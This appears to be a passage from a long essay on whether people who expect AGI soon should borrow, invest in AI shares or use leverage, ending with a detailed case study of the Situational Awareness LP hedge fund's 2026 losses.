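Needing money more after a job loss greatly lowers the interest rate that the illustrative saver should accept. Consider a small loan that they repay in one sum after five years. By then they have a 21% chance of being dead or rich, a 9% chance of having lost their job to AGI, and a 70% chance of still working as they do now. If a dollar of repayment hurt as much without a job as with one, the loan would be worth taking at up to 8.0% interest. But with a gamma of 1, each dollar matters 2.5 times as much to them after losing their job as it does today. The highest rate worth paying then falls to 4.6%, less than the US government pays. With a gamma of 2,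 the saver should refuse even an interest-free loan.

The argument for borrowing fails for this saver because they might lose their job. That risk matters much less to someone who, like Soares, gives little weight to mass unemployment. A risk-neutral borrower who sees a 29% chance of extinction within five years and doesn't fear job loss could afford to pay about 10% a year in interest.

In February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published a fictional memo, set in June 2028, that describes how such debts might go bad. A product manager who earned $180,000 a year loses her job to AI and drives for Uber for $45,000. Payments on the $300,000 mortgage from the earlier example would take 14% of her old pay and 54% of her new pay. Selling might not solve the problem, because her neighbors are losing their jobs too. In the memo, San Francisco home values fall 11% in a year.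 If she had put down $75,000 on a $375,000 house, that fall and selling costs of 6% would leave her with about $14,000 of her down payment.

The memo is a scenario, not a forecast. Most homeowners who lose their jobs in ordinary times keep paying their mortgages. TBBW's *If AI Replaces White-Collar Jobs, It Will Create a Chain Reaction*, a trade magazine article, cites a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia study in which 2.4% of employed borrowers defaulted on their mortgages, compared with 8.5% of unemployed ones. But most of those unemployed borrowers could expect to find another job, and the default rate would probably be much higher among people whose profession had disappeared.

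A bank's willingness to lend is poor evidence that a borrower is safe from the effects of AI. In *The Safe-Tail Paradox*, Hurlin and Pérignon (2026) point out that the people most exposed to AI tend to have the high incomes and stable jobs that banks associate with low risk. In their stress test of simulated loans resembling the French mortgage market, increasing AI adoption raised the capital that banks needed to hold about six times as much for the safest class of borrowers as for the riskiest. The simulation shows only what could happen, but it suggests that well-paid programmers may be able to borrow the most at a time when they should be especially careful.

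People who fear losing their jobs to AI may also have little to fall back on. The Boston Fed's *Worker survey* (2026) found that the share of American workers with this fear rose from 5% in December 2024 to just over 10% a year later. These workers were more likely than others to expect their saving rate to fall. The paper suggests that some of them may already have been short of money, in which case borrowing more would add to the strain.

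### Whether it is honest to borrow

Borrowing money without expecting to repay it can be fraud. A borrower who has decided not to repay, whatever happens, is deceiving the lender, and American bankruptcy courts can refuse to cancel the debt.

If a borrower expects extinction but will repay if the world survives, the lender suffers a real loss only if life goes on and the borrower has no money. If everyone dies, the lender has no use for the money either, and if AGI makes everyone rich, the borrower can easily repay. An honest borrower therefore needs a realistic way to repay both if life continues as normal and if they lose their job. This rules out borrowing as much as possible and spending it all, but not taking a loan they could repay from savings or by selling something they own.

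Borrowing raises a harder moral question for someone who expects to lose their job than for someone who expects the world to end, because the lender will still exist to bear the loss. Suppose a translator thinks AI will end their career within two years and takes out a loan based on their current salary. The bank is relying on income that the translator doesn't expect to earn. Family members could suffer too, particularly a parent who guaranteed the loan or a spouse who shares the house.

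### When a loan still makes sense

Two of the objections can defeat the argument for borrowing completely. A person with no good use for the money gains nothing by borrowing, however soon they expect AGI. A person who takes seriously the chance of losing their income will usually find that a loan would hurt them more in that case than it would help them in others. Lenders' limits, ordinary caution and the duty to repay only reduce how much to borrow. Someone can respect all three by borrowing no more than they could repay if AGI did not arrive and their pay fell sharply.

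Very few people who expect AGI soon would meet all these conditions for borrowing to spend on themselves. They would need a high chance of extinction or abundance within the term of the loan, little fear of unemployment, and an urgent purchase that their savings couldn't cover. Old age or illness can make a purchase urgent, but for reasons that have little to do with AI.

Donors have a somewhat better case for borrowing, because they may be able to repay the loan from money they planned to give away later. A donor who intends to give $445 a month to AI safety work for the next five years could instead borrow $20,000 at 12%, donate it all today, and repay the loan with the $445 a month. The charity would receive $20,000 now instead of $26,700 over five years, and the donor's own spending would stay the same.

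Whether the loan helps depends on when the charity needs the money. If AGI arrives after one year, the borrower has given $20,000 and the monthly donor only $5,300. The monthly donor catches up after three years and nine months, and from then on has given more. The loan is worthwhile only if the donor thinks AGI will probably arrive before then, or that early donations do much more good than later ones. A borrower who loses their job also has to keep repaying the bank, while a monthly donor can stop giving.

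## Which AI investments to hold, and with how much leverage

Someone who expects AGI soon can also try to profit from the forecast by buying AI-exposed assets before other investors adopt the same view. An unusual profit depends on AGI arriving sooner than prices imply, because a stock whose price already reflects a coming boom is unlikely to jump when the boom starts. The investor also has to own companies that keep a good part of the gains instead of losing them to competitors, customers or governments, and the profit has to arrive while money is still useful.

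These conditions are hard to meet. The illustrative saver sees a 60% chance of AGI within ten years. Of the 85 percentage points the saver assigns to AGI outcomes, 25 are for outcomes with job loss, so the chance that AGI arrives within ten years and leaves the saver in need of money is about 18% (60% × 25/85). If the shares they choose have an even chance of capturing the gains, the chance that the bet pays off when they need the money is about 9%. A dollar is worth 2.5 times as much to the saver after job loss as it is today, so a bet that paid only in this case would have to return about 4.5 times the stake to be worth as much as spending the money now.

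Shares are a better bet than that, because they usually keep some value if AGI comes late and can rise before it comes. *My simple AGI investment & insurance strategy*, a 2024 post on LessWrong, argues that even if AI automates large parts of the economy "only" in 2030, progress before then could persuade other investors that AGI is coming and push prices up. An investor could then sell at a profit even if AGI never arrives.

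### How the advice of 2023 turned out

Much of the practical advice goes back to a LessWrong dialogue from November 2023, *How to (hopefully ethically) make money off of AGI*. Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, asked three people how he should invest: Zvi Mowshowitz, who once traded at Jane Street Capital; Will Eden, a biotechnology investor; and Noah Kreutter, a quantitative trader. Afterward, Habryka planned to put about half his portfolio into broad index funds and 20% into a technology or AI fund. He would put 3% to 5% into each of Nvidia, TSMC, Microsoft, Google, ASML and Amazon, and 2% to 5% into call options.

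The table shows how much some of these investments have returned since then, excluding dividends. The latest index levels come from The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026), and Nvidia's midday price from Faisal's *Nvidia Shares Slide 8% as It Is Expected to Miss Its 10-Q* (2026).

| Investment | November 6, 2023 | December 4, 2026 | $10,000 became |
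|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large US companies) | 4,366 | 7,297 | $16,700 |
| Nasdaq Composite (mostly technology) | 13,519 | 24,187 | $17,900 |
| Nvidia (adjusted for a share split) | $46 | $140 | about $30,000 |

Following the advice made money, but a general bet on technology did only slightly better than the whole market. The large gains went to people who held the right few companies.

They also had to endure a severe fall in AI shares. Nvidia peaked on October 6, 2026. On October 22, an index of chip shares lost 6.7% as investors doubted AI spending would pay off, according to EconoTimes' *Semiconductor Index Drops 6.7% as Nasdaq Slides on AI Spending Doubts* (2026). Another rout followed on November 5, which Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Plunges 1,421 Points in Tech Rout* attributes to high valuations and a possible slowdown in data center building. By November 20, Nvidia was about 48% below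 its peak and the Nasdaq Composite had lost all its gains for the year, according to 이 (2026) in *뉴욕증시, 나스닥 5.3% 폭락...기술주 매도세 극심*. The S&P 500 rose 5.6% the following week, but AI shares fell sharply again on December 4.

On November 10, during this fall in AI share prices, the AI Futures Project published its forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. So evidence for short timelines can accumulate while AI shares get cheaper, and an investor who expects share prices to rise with that evidence may have to wait a long time.

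### Chipmakers and cloud companies

If AGI needs enormous amounts of computing, companies that make chips or rent out data centers could sell everything they produce at high prices. But even in a world with AGI, they could disappoint their shareholders if rival chips push prices down or companies build more data centers than customers will pay for. According to the Associated Press's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026), investors' main worry is whether AI can bring in enough profit to justify what companies are spending on it. A report that OpenAI was behind its revenue targets added to that worry.

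Oracle, which builds data centers for AI companies, shows how much the choice of company matters. On December 4 its shares fell to their lowest level in more than three years. Anyone who had bought them in the previous three years and still held them had lost money before dividends, even though AI had advanced enormously over that time.

The dot-com boom is an older example. Monevator's *Weekend reading*, a 2024 post on a British investing site, describes an analysis by John Reckenthaler of Morningstar of how people did if they put all their money into internet shares in 1999. Unless they bought and held Amazon, they beat inflation but did worse than the market as a whole, even though they were right that the internet would change the world.

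Individual companies also have problems unrelated to AGI. Nvidia's shares fell about 8% on December 4 amid reports that it would miss the deadline for its quarterly filing. It then confirmed the delay and cited "material weaknesses", according to MarketWatch's *Nvidia's stock falls further as 10-Q filing is delayed* (2026). TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips in Taiwan, where a Chinese attack could destroy its business just as demand peaked. Mowshowitz avoided the shares for that reason. Kreutter held TSMC because he thought nothing else could replace it, but almost entirely through call options, which limited his possible losses.

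Buying an AI fund does not reliably solve the problem. When Eden looked one up during the dialogue, its largest holdings included Meitu, a Chinese maker of photo apps, and MicroStrategy, a software company best known for owning bitcoin.

### Shares in the AI labs

Shares in AI labs are the most direct bet on AGI, but the public couldn't buy shares in OpenAI or Anthropic in 2023. Habryka wondered about buying some from employees, which would have been very profitable. Anthropic's valuation rose from about $4 billion in 2023 to $183 billion by September 2025, although new shares diluted early holders' stakes.

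Anthropic has since become the first major frontier lab to go public, at $83 a share. The shares reached $115 on their first day of trading and stood at $91.88 on November 27, according to the Associated Press's *Stocks jump to close out erratic week* (2026). Someone who bought at the high had lost 20% in just over a week. The people who made fortunes had taken the risk years earlier, when few others had the chance to.

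A lab could build AGI and still earn poor returns for its shareholders. Competitors might match it within months and force prices down, or a government might take control of a technology it considered too dangerous to leave in private hands. Shares in private labs are also hard to sell quickly, and Mowshowitz advised investors who expect rapid change to demand a larger discount than usual for this.

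Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415* notes that outsiders can own part of the labs indirectly by buying shares in Google, Amazon and Microsoft, but recommends against putting everything into such shares. These companies' other businesses, such as online retail, dilute the stake, and AGI might help or destroy those businesses.

### Index funds

Because picking winners is difficult, Eden's approach was to own the whole market. A company automatically makes up more of a market-tracking fund as it grows and less as it shrinks. If AGI makes the whole economy richer, a broad fund should gain even if the profits go to unexpected companies. He thought thousands of companies might each end up producing a trillion dollars of value.

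Habryka objected that holding only index funds means deferring completely to the market. He thought he knew something about AI that most investors didn't, and wanted to bet 20% to 40% of his portfolio on it. But index funds already include a large bet on AI. On December 4, the S&P 500 fell about 1.5% even though more of its companies rose than fell, because the biggest AI companies make up so much of its value. An investor with half their money in the index and half in Nvidia and its peers is therefore less diversified than they may think.

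Index funds could do badly despite AGI if most of the gains went to private companies, or if AI ruined more listed businesses than it helped. Higher interest rates could also hold share prices down, as Mowshowitz pointed out, although Eden and Kreutter expected growth to outweigh this.

### Call options on the whole market

The 2024 strategy also avoids picking winners, but aims for a much larger payoff. It involves buying two- to three-year call options on broad indexes, with strike prices (the fixed prices at which the holder can buy) 30% or 40% above the current level. These options are cheap because big indexes rarely rise so far so fast. The strategy is based on the view that option sellers underestimate how much AGI, or the expectation of it, could lift the market. If the market rises far enough, the profit makes up for skills that AI has made worthless. Otherwise, the money spent on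 the options is lost.

Suppose someone followed the strategy at the end of March 2024, when the S&P 500 stood near 5,250, and bought two options that expire in December 2026. The costs in the table are estimates from a standard pricing formula, assuming 14% annual volatility. The other rows show what each option would pay if it expired at that day's index level.

| | Strike price 6,825 (30% higher) | Strike price 7,350 (40% higher) |
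|---|---|---|
| Estimated cost | $150 | $90 |
| October 22, 2026 (index at 7,663) | $838 | $313 |
| November 20, 2026 (index at 6,910) | $85 | nothing |
| December 4, 2026 (index at 7,297) | $472 | nothing |

On October 22, the pair would have paid nearly five times its cost. Four weeks later, after the index had fallen about 10%, it would have paid about a third of its cost. It is now worth about twice its cost, all from the option with the lower strike price. Although the index has risen 39% in less than three years, the other option will expire worthless unless the market rises in the next two weeks.

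The author reported that the options had doubled within months, but attributed part of the gain to lucky timing around Federal Reserve announcements. In a comment about 18 months later, the author wrote that the thesis had been "basically right" and that probably only concentrated positions in AI shares would have done better. Both claims were fair at the time, but over the following year the outcome depended heavily on the options' expiry date.

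### Bets against long-term bonds

Kreutter also recommended betting against long-term government bonds. If AGI makes growth much faster, businesses will compete to borrow and interest rates will rise. Existing bonds with lower fixed payments will then lose value. To profit from this, an investor borrows a bond, sells it, and hopes to buy it back later for less. Until then, they have to pay the bond's interest to the lender.

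This bet could fail to pay off even if AGI arrives. A central bank might hold rates down, or frightened investors might buy government bonds for safety. Mowshowitz worried that rates could fall for a few years before rising, leaving the investor with no money by the time the prediction came true. Eden would not have made the bet in 2023 either.

Their caution was justified. The yield on ten-year US government bonds fell from about 4.7% when the dialogue appeared in 2023 to about 3.6% by September 2024, so someone betting against a ten-year bond would have lost about $8 for every $100 sold. The yield has since risen to 5.01%. The investor could now buy the same bond back for about $2 less than they sold it for, but would have paid about $14 in interest while waiting. Interest on the cash from the sale could offset much of that cost, if the broker passed it on.

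The recent rise in yields owes more to inflation than to AGI. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026) reports that traders almost fully expect the Federal Reserve to raise rates in December, and the Associated Press attributes this to high inflation. Betting on higher yields also failed to protect people who owned AI shares. On November 20, when Nvidia lost 14%, investors bought bonds for safety and the ten-year yield fell by 0.14 percentage points, so the bet on yields lost money too.

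A simpler precaution is to keep cash in short-term government bills instead of long-term bonds. Bills lose almost no value when rates rise, and the owner can soon reinvest at the higher rate.

### How much to invest

In 1969 the economist Robert Merton worked out how much of their wealth an investor should put into a risky asset:

share of wealth to invest = expected excess return ÷ (gamma × variance)

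The excess return is what the asset earns above a safe investment such as government bills. Variance is the square of volatility, which measures how far yearly returns typically differ from their average. A group of chip shares could plausibly have a volatility of 40%, which gives a variance of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If the expected excess return on these shares is 10%, an investor with a gamma of 1 should hold 0.10 ÷ 0.16 = 62.5% of their wealth in them.

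| Expected excess return | Gamma of 1 | Gamma of 2 | Gamma of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 62.5% | 31% | 21% |
| 30% a year | 187.5% | 94% | 62.5% |

Expecting an excess return of 30% is an extremely strong belief. If safe investments pay 5%, it means expecting the shares to grow on average to about 4.5 times their present value in five years, including the futures in which AGI comes late or other companies win. But only the person with a gamma of 1 has a reason to borrow. Someone with the same belief and a gamma of 3 should keep more than a third of their wealth out of AI shares, so even a strong believer may have no use for leverage.

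People whose forecasts are right can also lose money if they use too much leverage. Gains and losses compound, and a portfolio that loses half its value has to double to recover. The next table shows the median investor's yearly gain or loss compared with holding cash, if they keep their leverage constant.

| Share of wealth invested | Excess return of 10% | Excess return of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 62.5% | +3% | +17% |
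| 100% | +2% | +25% |
| 200% (twice leveraged) | −11% | +32% |
| 400% (four times leveraged) | −59% | −8% |

At four times leverage, the typical investor ends up with less than if they had held cash, even though the shares earn an average of 30% a year more than cash. A few very lucky investors make enough to raise the average across investors.

Overconfidence has a similar effect. If someone expects a 30% return, invests 187.5% of their wealth and gets 10%, they typically fall behind cash by about 9% a year. If they had invested half as much, they would have finished about 2% a year ahead. Since nobody can measure the expected return on AI shares precisely, it makes sense to hold considerably less than the formula gives.

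Merton's formula also assumes that prices move smoothly enough for investors to adjust their holdings as prices change, but Nvidia's shares fell 14% in one day. The formula leaves out wages too, although workers who could lose their jobs to AI may want AI shares as insurance.

### Margin loans and options

An investor who does want leverage can borrow from a broker or buy call options. With $100,000 of their own and four times leverage, they would borrow $300,000 and hold $400,000 of shares. A 25% fall in the shares would wipe out their $100,000. If the lender required the investor's equity to stay at or above 15% of the shares' current value, it would force a sale after a fall of about 12%. American brokers usually lend ordinary customers no more than half the price of their shares. Professional investors can borrow more, and futures contracts provide similar leverage.

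The fall in AI shares would have ruined many such investors. Inquisitr's *S&P 500 and Dow enter correction as AI stocks sell off* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq-100, an index of large Nasdaq companies, was briefly more than 20% below its recent high on November 20. That would have cost someone with four times leverage over 80% of their stake. Nvidia's 48% fall would have cost an investor with only twice leverage 96% of their stake, though a lender would have sold the shares long before then. Situational Awareness LP, a hedge fund that traded on an AGI forecast with borrowed money, nearly failed.

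Margin loans have another drawback for people who expect AGI, because their interest rates move with short-term rates, which may rise enormously if growth takes off. Eden imagined rates of 50%, at which an investor with twice leverage would pay half their own stake in interest every year. He also imagined trading bots causing a sudden 75% crash. An investor who had put in $100,000 and borrowed another $100,000 would then still owe the broker $50,000 after selling everything.

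Call options avoid these dangers, because nobody can force the buyer to sell when prices fall, and the buyer can lose only the premium (the price of the option). Kreutter noted that buyers also lock in the interest rate, because it is built into the premium. The 2024 strategy uses options instead of futures because a badly timed futures bet could lose far more than the original stake.

Investors pay for this protection through *time decay*, the value an option loses as its expiry date approaches. Suppose an index stands at 100 and an investor buys a two-year call option with a strike price of 130. With volatility of 17% and interest at 4%, the standard formula gives a premium of about $3.40. If the index is still at 100 a year later, the option is worth about $0.85. If it has risen to 110, the option is worth about $2.60, so the investor has lost about 23% while the owner of an index fund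 has gained 10%.

Options also cost more when investors are nervous. At a volatility of 25%, the same option costs about $7.40, and the index has to pass 137, instead of 133, before the buyer makes a profit at expiry. The VIX, which measures the volatility that option prices imply for the next month, was 17 when the 2024 author called options "fairly cheap". It reached 35.89 on November 20. Prices for two-year options move less than the VIX, but someone who waits for a crash to buy protection will probably overpay.

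Inexperienced investors can lose money through simple mistakes too. Habryka once ran a pretend portfolio based on stock tips from LessWrong. Its options betting against the truck maker Nikola grew to more than 60% of the total, then went to zero because they expired while he wasn't checking. Mowshowitz warned that it is very easy to buy ten or a hundred times more than intended. Most people in the dialogue's audience can justify no more leverage than a few percent of their portfolio in long-dated options.

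### Profiting from companies one thinks dangerous

Some people with short timelines think AI companies are endangering everyone. Habryka saw two reasons they might do harm by owning the companies' shares. A higher share price helps a company raise money and makes hiring cheaper, because technology companies pay employees partly in shares. Owning the shares may also distort the owner's judgment. Someone who wants governments to restrict AI has a harder time thinking clearly about restrictions that would cost them a large part of their savings. He had tried to persuade friends at AI companies to get rid of their shares for this reason.

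The others mostly thought small investors could buy with a clear conscience. Someone who buys Microsoft shares on the stock market pays the previous owner, and Microsoft gets nothing directly. A purchase of $10,000 is one part in 300 million of a company worth $3 trillion. Mowshowitz argued that Microsoft and Google had so much money in 2023 that their share prices hardly affected what they spent on AI. He was much more worried about investing in OpenAI or Anthropic, where new money could make a difference, and Eden felt the same about funding a startup early if it had no interest in safety.

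The argument that big companies have unlimited money is weaker now. Investors spent November worrying about how companies would finance their data centers, and a company that depends on outside funding benefits more from a high share price. Buying newly issued shares when a lab goes public also funds the lab directly, unlike buying them later. Even so, an ordinary investor's purchase is far too small to change how fast AI develops.

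Defenders of investing add that the profits could do good, because people who worry about AI could use them to support sympathetic politicians or hire leading researchers away from the labs. Habryka suggested a fund that would buy shares from safety researchers, so that they could speak out or call for a halt without ruining themselves. He noted, though, that companies often forbid employees to hedge their holdings. But the profits help only if they arrive early enough to spend, and investors who plan to give the money away may find reasons to keep it.

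The concern about judgment is more serious for most people, because it depends on how much of their own wealth is at stake, not on the size of the company. Mowshowitz wasn't worried about his own holdings, which were a small hedge against much larger risks in his life. Someone with 5% of their savings in Nvidia probably doesn't need to worry either. A person who advises governments on AI, or decides whether a model is safe to release, has good reason to own only a broad index fund, since a large holding could bias their decisions and would give others grounds to distrust them.

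## Situational Awareness LP: an AGI forecast traded with borrowed money

Leopold Aschenbrenner has made the best-known attempt to get rich by betting that AGI will arrive soon. OpenAI fired him as a researcher in April 2024, officially for leaking internal information. Two months later he published *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*, a 165-page essay series that predicted AGI by about 2027 and, roughly a year later, superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He also named his new hedge fund Situational Awareness. Hedge funds invest for institutions and rich people, and unlike most ordinary funds they can borrow heavily and bet on prices falling.

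By early July 2026, Situational Awareness LP had about $45 billion. On July 30 it sold most of its listed shares to a rival to repay its lenders, and it lost 67% that month.

### Chips up, software down

Aschenbrenner thought investors had barely begun to take AGI seriously. "If AGI were priced in tomorrow, you could maybe make 100x," he said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2024 (Goldman, 2025, *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*). His fund bought shares in companies that supply chips, memory, data centers and electricity. It also shorted software and outsourcing companies whose work he expected AI to take over, selling borrowed shares to profit if their prices fell.

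One of the fund's most successful investments was SK Hynix, a Korean memory-chip maker. *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (晓静, 2026), a Chinese summary of the fund's November letter to investors, reports that the fund first bought the shares at about 180,000 won and that they later reached 2.92 million. The fund also began buying a private stake in Anthropic in early 2025, when the company was worth about $60 billion.

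The first backers included Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. Carl Shulman, who had long worked on AI forecasting, became director of research. A spokesperson told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had "almost all of his net worth" in the fund.

The fund started with just over $100 million and gained 47% after fees in the first half of 2025. By early 2026 it had more than $4 billion, and by the end of June almost $40 billion.

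### Whether the reported figures agree

The reported returns are consistent with one another. AI World's *The big AI short that broke Situational Awareness* (2026) cites a letter, seen by the Financial Times, that reported a 439% gain after fees in the first half of 2026. Sen and Saini of Reuters reported the July loss, and Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* gives the third-quarter result. The table applies these returns to $100 invested on January 1.

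| Date | Reported return | Value of the investment |
|---|---|---|
| End of June | +439% since January | $539 |
| End of July | −67% in July | $178 |
| End of September | −65% since June | $189 |

The last figure is 5.39 times 0.35, and it matches the 88.5% gain the fund reports for the year through September. The difference between the July and third-quarter losses implies that the fund gained about 6% over August and September.

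Reports of the fund's size are less consistent. A 67% loss would turn $45 billion into about $15 billion, but most reports say about $10 billion remained. On July 30, CNBC called it a $24 billion fund in Faber (2026), *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses*. A day later, it gave the $45 billion peak in Son (2026), *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund*. Withdrawals and reporters' different definitions of assets could each explain part of the gap.

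Many investors did much worse than the 88.5% gain suggests, because they joined later. Someone who invested at the end of June had lost 65% by the end of September. *Awareness of a Leveraged Situation* (Sosnick, 2026) estimates that the fund took in up to $20 billion of new money. If it added $20 billion to its existing $4 billion and shrank to $10 billion with few withdrawals, investors as a group lost more than half of what they had in the fund, even though it reports a large gain for the year.

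### The collapse in July

On July 24, Aschenbrenner told investors that falling AI share prices had created the best opportunity to buy since early 2025, according to The Energy Mag's *Aschenbrenner’s $24B AI Hedge Fund Unwinds Trades After Losses*. Prices kept falling as investors doubted that spending on data centers would pay off. Nebius, Sandisk and CoreWeave, among the fund's largest disclosed holdings in the spring, each fell more than 35% in July. Meanwhile, the software and outsourcing shares the fund had sold short rose 30% to 50%.

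Short positions can protect a fund if the whole market falls, but this time the S&P 500 stayed near its record high. The fund's two main bets both depended on optimism about AI. When some of that optimism faded, investors sold chipmakers and bought back the software companies that AI had seemed likely to destroy, so the fund lost money on both bets. Aschenbrenner had also shorted Micron, an American memory maker, to offset the risk of owning SK Hynix and the Japanese company Kioxia, but that hedge failed too because Micron fell much less than they did.

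Reports differ on how much leverage the fund used. Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, cites the Wall Street Journal's figure of three to four times. She describes this as borrowing three to four dollars for every dollar of capital, which would be leverage of four to five times. The figures in the November letter are much lower. For every $100 of its own money, the fund held about $160 of shares and was short another $100.

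Both accounts could be roughly right, because leverage rises as a fund loses money. On the letter's figures, the fund had $260 of positions for each $100 of capital, or 2.6 times. If the shares it owned fell 15% and the ones it had shorted rose 10%, it would lose $34, leaving $246 of positions on $66 of capital, or 3.7 times. The letter's figures also fit the size of the loss. If the shares it owned had fallen 30% and its shorts had risen 19% on average, the fund would have lost 67% of its capital. If it had owned shares worth four times its capital, the same 30% fall would have lost it everything.

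Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan demanded more collateral. The fund tried to sell $3.5 billion of its Anthropic stake to two venture capital firms, but the deal failed. It then negotiated past midnight with two larger hedge funds, Citadel and Millennium. Before the market opened on July 30, Citadel bought most of the fund's listed portfolio at more than 10% below market value. The fund paid off its lenders and kept the Anthropic stake.

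### How a margin call makes a temporary loss permanent

Suppose a fund has $100 million of its own, borrows $150 million and buys $250 million of shares. Its lender requires the fund's own money to be at least 30% of the shares' value.

| What happens | Shares held | Debt | Fund's own money | Own money ÷ shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fund buys the shares | $250m | $150m | $100m | 40% |
| Prices fall 20% | $200m | $150m | $50m | 25% |
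| It sells $33m of shares to meet the margin call | $167m | $117m | $50m | 30% |
| Its selling pushes prices down another 5% | $158m | $117m | $42m | 26% |
| It sells everything at a 10% discount | none | none | $26m | – |

The first fall halves the fund's own money and triggers the margin call. Selling shares to meet it reduces the debt but also lowers the price of the shares the fund still owns, so the lender makes another margin call. The fund then sells everything to a buyer who can demand a discount because the fund has no time to find a better offer. Even if prices fully recover the next day, the fund has only $26 million. An investor who had bought $100 million of the same shares without borrowing would have $100 million again.

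The second round of selling happens because the fund is large compared with the market for the shares it holds. A person selling $30,000 of Nvidia doesn't move the price, but Situational Awareness owned so much of some smaller companies that its sales did. According to the Wall Street Journal, rival traders worked out what it held and bet against those shares, expecting that it would be forced to sell. Short positions add to the problem because a fund closes them by buying shares, which raises the price of the shares it still has to buy back. Aschenbrenner described "vulnerability begetting more vulnerability" and compared the process to a bank run.

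The sale ended the pressure, and the shares rallied the same day. Sosnick estimates that Citadel probably made a double-digit percentage gain in less than a day. Individuals may get even less time than Aschenbrenner did, since some brokers sell a customer's shares as soon as the collateral falls short, without asking for more money first.

### The aftermath

Aschenbrenner told investors on July 30 that he took full responsibility, and the fund stopped borrowing. Within about a week it had made a new $400 million bet, according to *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value* (Stanciuc, 2026).

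The losses also affected the trading firm Jane Street, which had invested in the fund. Jane Street lost about $15 billion in July, its first losing month in about a decade (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026, *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month*). Only part of that came from Situational Awareness, as Jane Street had also made losing bets on Asian shares. Jane Street said its stake was flat for the year, although the fund was up nearly 80% at the end of July. It may have added money after much of the year's gain, which could explain the difference.

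In August the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, subpoenaed large banks about the fund's trading. Such an inquiry doesn't mean the fund is the target of an investigation, and it can end without any action (Parmar, Doherty and White, 2026, *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness*). The fund said it would cooperate.

On November 24 Aschenbrenner sent investors a letter of more than 160 pages, in which he summarized his new rule on risk as "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never." According to Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*, the fund has suspended short selling, is hiring a chief risk officer and isn't accepting new money. But Aschenbrenner expects to sell short again one day, and possibly to borrow again at lower levels. Hedgeweek's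 *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* says he has already discussed new loans with banks and may raise more capital in 2027.

The rule would leave little room for borrowing if he applied it strictly. SharonAI, a data center company that was the fund's largest disclosed holding at the end of September, fell 58% in October. An investor with 1.6 times their own money in a portfolio that fell that far would lose 93% of what they put in.

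### What the quarterly filings leave out

Many amateur investors followed Aschenbrenner through his 13F filings, the quarterly lists of US-listed holdings that large investment managers must give the SEC. These filings are a poor guide to how a fund is doing. They leave out short positions, most foreign shares, private companies, cash and debt. They also list an option at the full value of the shares it covers. If a fund pays $50 million for put options on $1 billion of Nvidia shares, the filing shows a $1 billion position, even though the fund is betting that Nvidia will fall.

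Some journalists probably misread the put options. The Free Press' *How to Lose $35 Billion* says that Aschenbrenner "loaded up" on Micron and on VanEck Semiconductor, a fund of chip shares. But Bankless' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's 'Situational Awareness' Files 13F Quarterly Investment Disclosure* quotes a post that lists both among his end-of-March bets against chip companies, and the November letter says he was short Micron in July.

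The missing private holdings can mislead readers too. In *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies*, Goldman (2026) concluded from a February filing that Aschenbrenner was betting mainly on electricity and computing power instead of AI labs. But the fund already owned part of Anthropic, which later became its largest position.

Situational Awareness LP's reported holdings fell by 92% between June and September, while its investors lost 65%, according to *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI Fund Cut Its Reported Holdings 92% in One Quarter* (Beren, 2026). The filing showed the sale to Citadel but not the fund's remaining Anthropic shares. Now that Anthropic has gone public, that stake, worth roughly $5 billion, should appear in the next filing if the fund still owns it. Its reported holdings could then rise from $1.6 billion to more than $6 billion even if the fund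 buys nothing.

Managers also have up to 45 days after each quarter to file their holdings. The list for the end of June was due in mid-August, two weeks after Citadel had bought most of what was on it. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* points out that outsiders can't tell from the September filing whether the fund still owned SharonAI when the price collapsed.

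### Leverage

Leverage nearly destroyed a fund that had chosen its investments well for two years. Without borrowing or short positions, it might have lost about a third of its money in July instead of two thirds. It might not have recovered all of that loss, since AI shares rose again but then fell sharply in October and November. But no bank could have made it sell, and it would not have given Citadel a 10% discount.

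The earliest investors still did very well. In June the Wall Street Journal reported that the fund had gained 1,000% since it opened, including 270% in the first five months of 2026. The 439% gain by the end of June implies that it rose about 46% that month. Someone who invested at the start would have had about 16 times their money at the end of June and more than five times by the end of September. Leverage probably contributed a lot to that return, but keeping it depended on finding a buyer overnight. If Citadel had walked away or demanded a much larger discount, the same investor might have lost nearly everything.

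Cliff Asness, who runs the investment firm AQR, told The Free Press that the lesson was "You never go full Kelly". Full Kelly is the bet size that gives the fastest long-run growth, and it corresponds to a gamma of 1 in Merton's formula. It accounts for risk, though The Free Press describes it as ignoring risk entirely. But it includes no safety margin in case the investor is overconfident. Aschenbrenner wrote in November that the fund had "learned how wrong we could be".

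Few other funds allow a fair comparison. Value Aligned Research Advisors, a New Jersey firm, also launched an AI-focused hedge fund in 2025, but private funds don't have to publish their returns. Jane Street also invested early in Anthropic and the data center company CoreWeave, but it is a different kind of business. It could absorb its July loss because it had already earned more than $40 billion from trading that year.

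### The forecast

The fund's collapse and its earlier gains are both weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. AI shares can fall while the technology improves quickly. SK Hynix became so valuable because of a shortage of memory chips, and strong demand for ordinary AI products was enough to cause that shortage.

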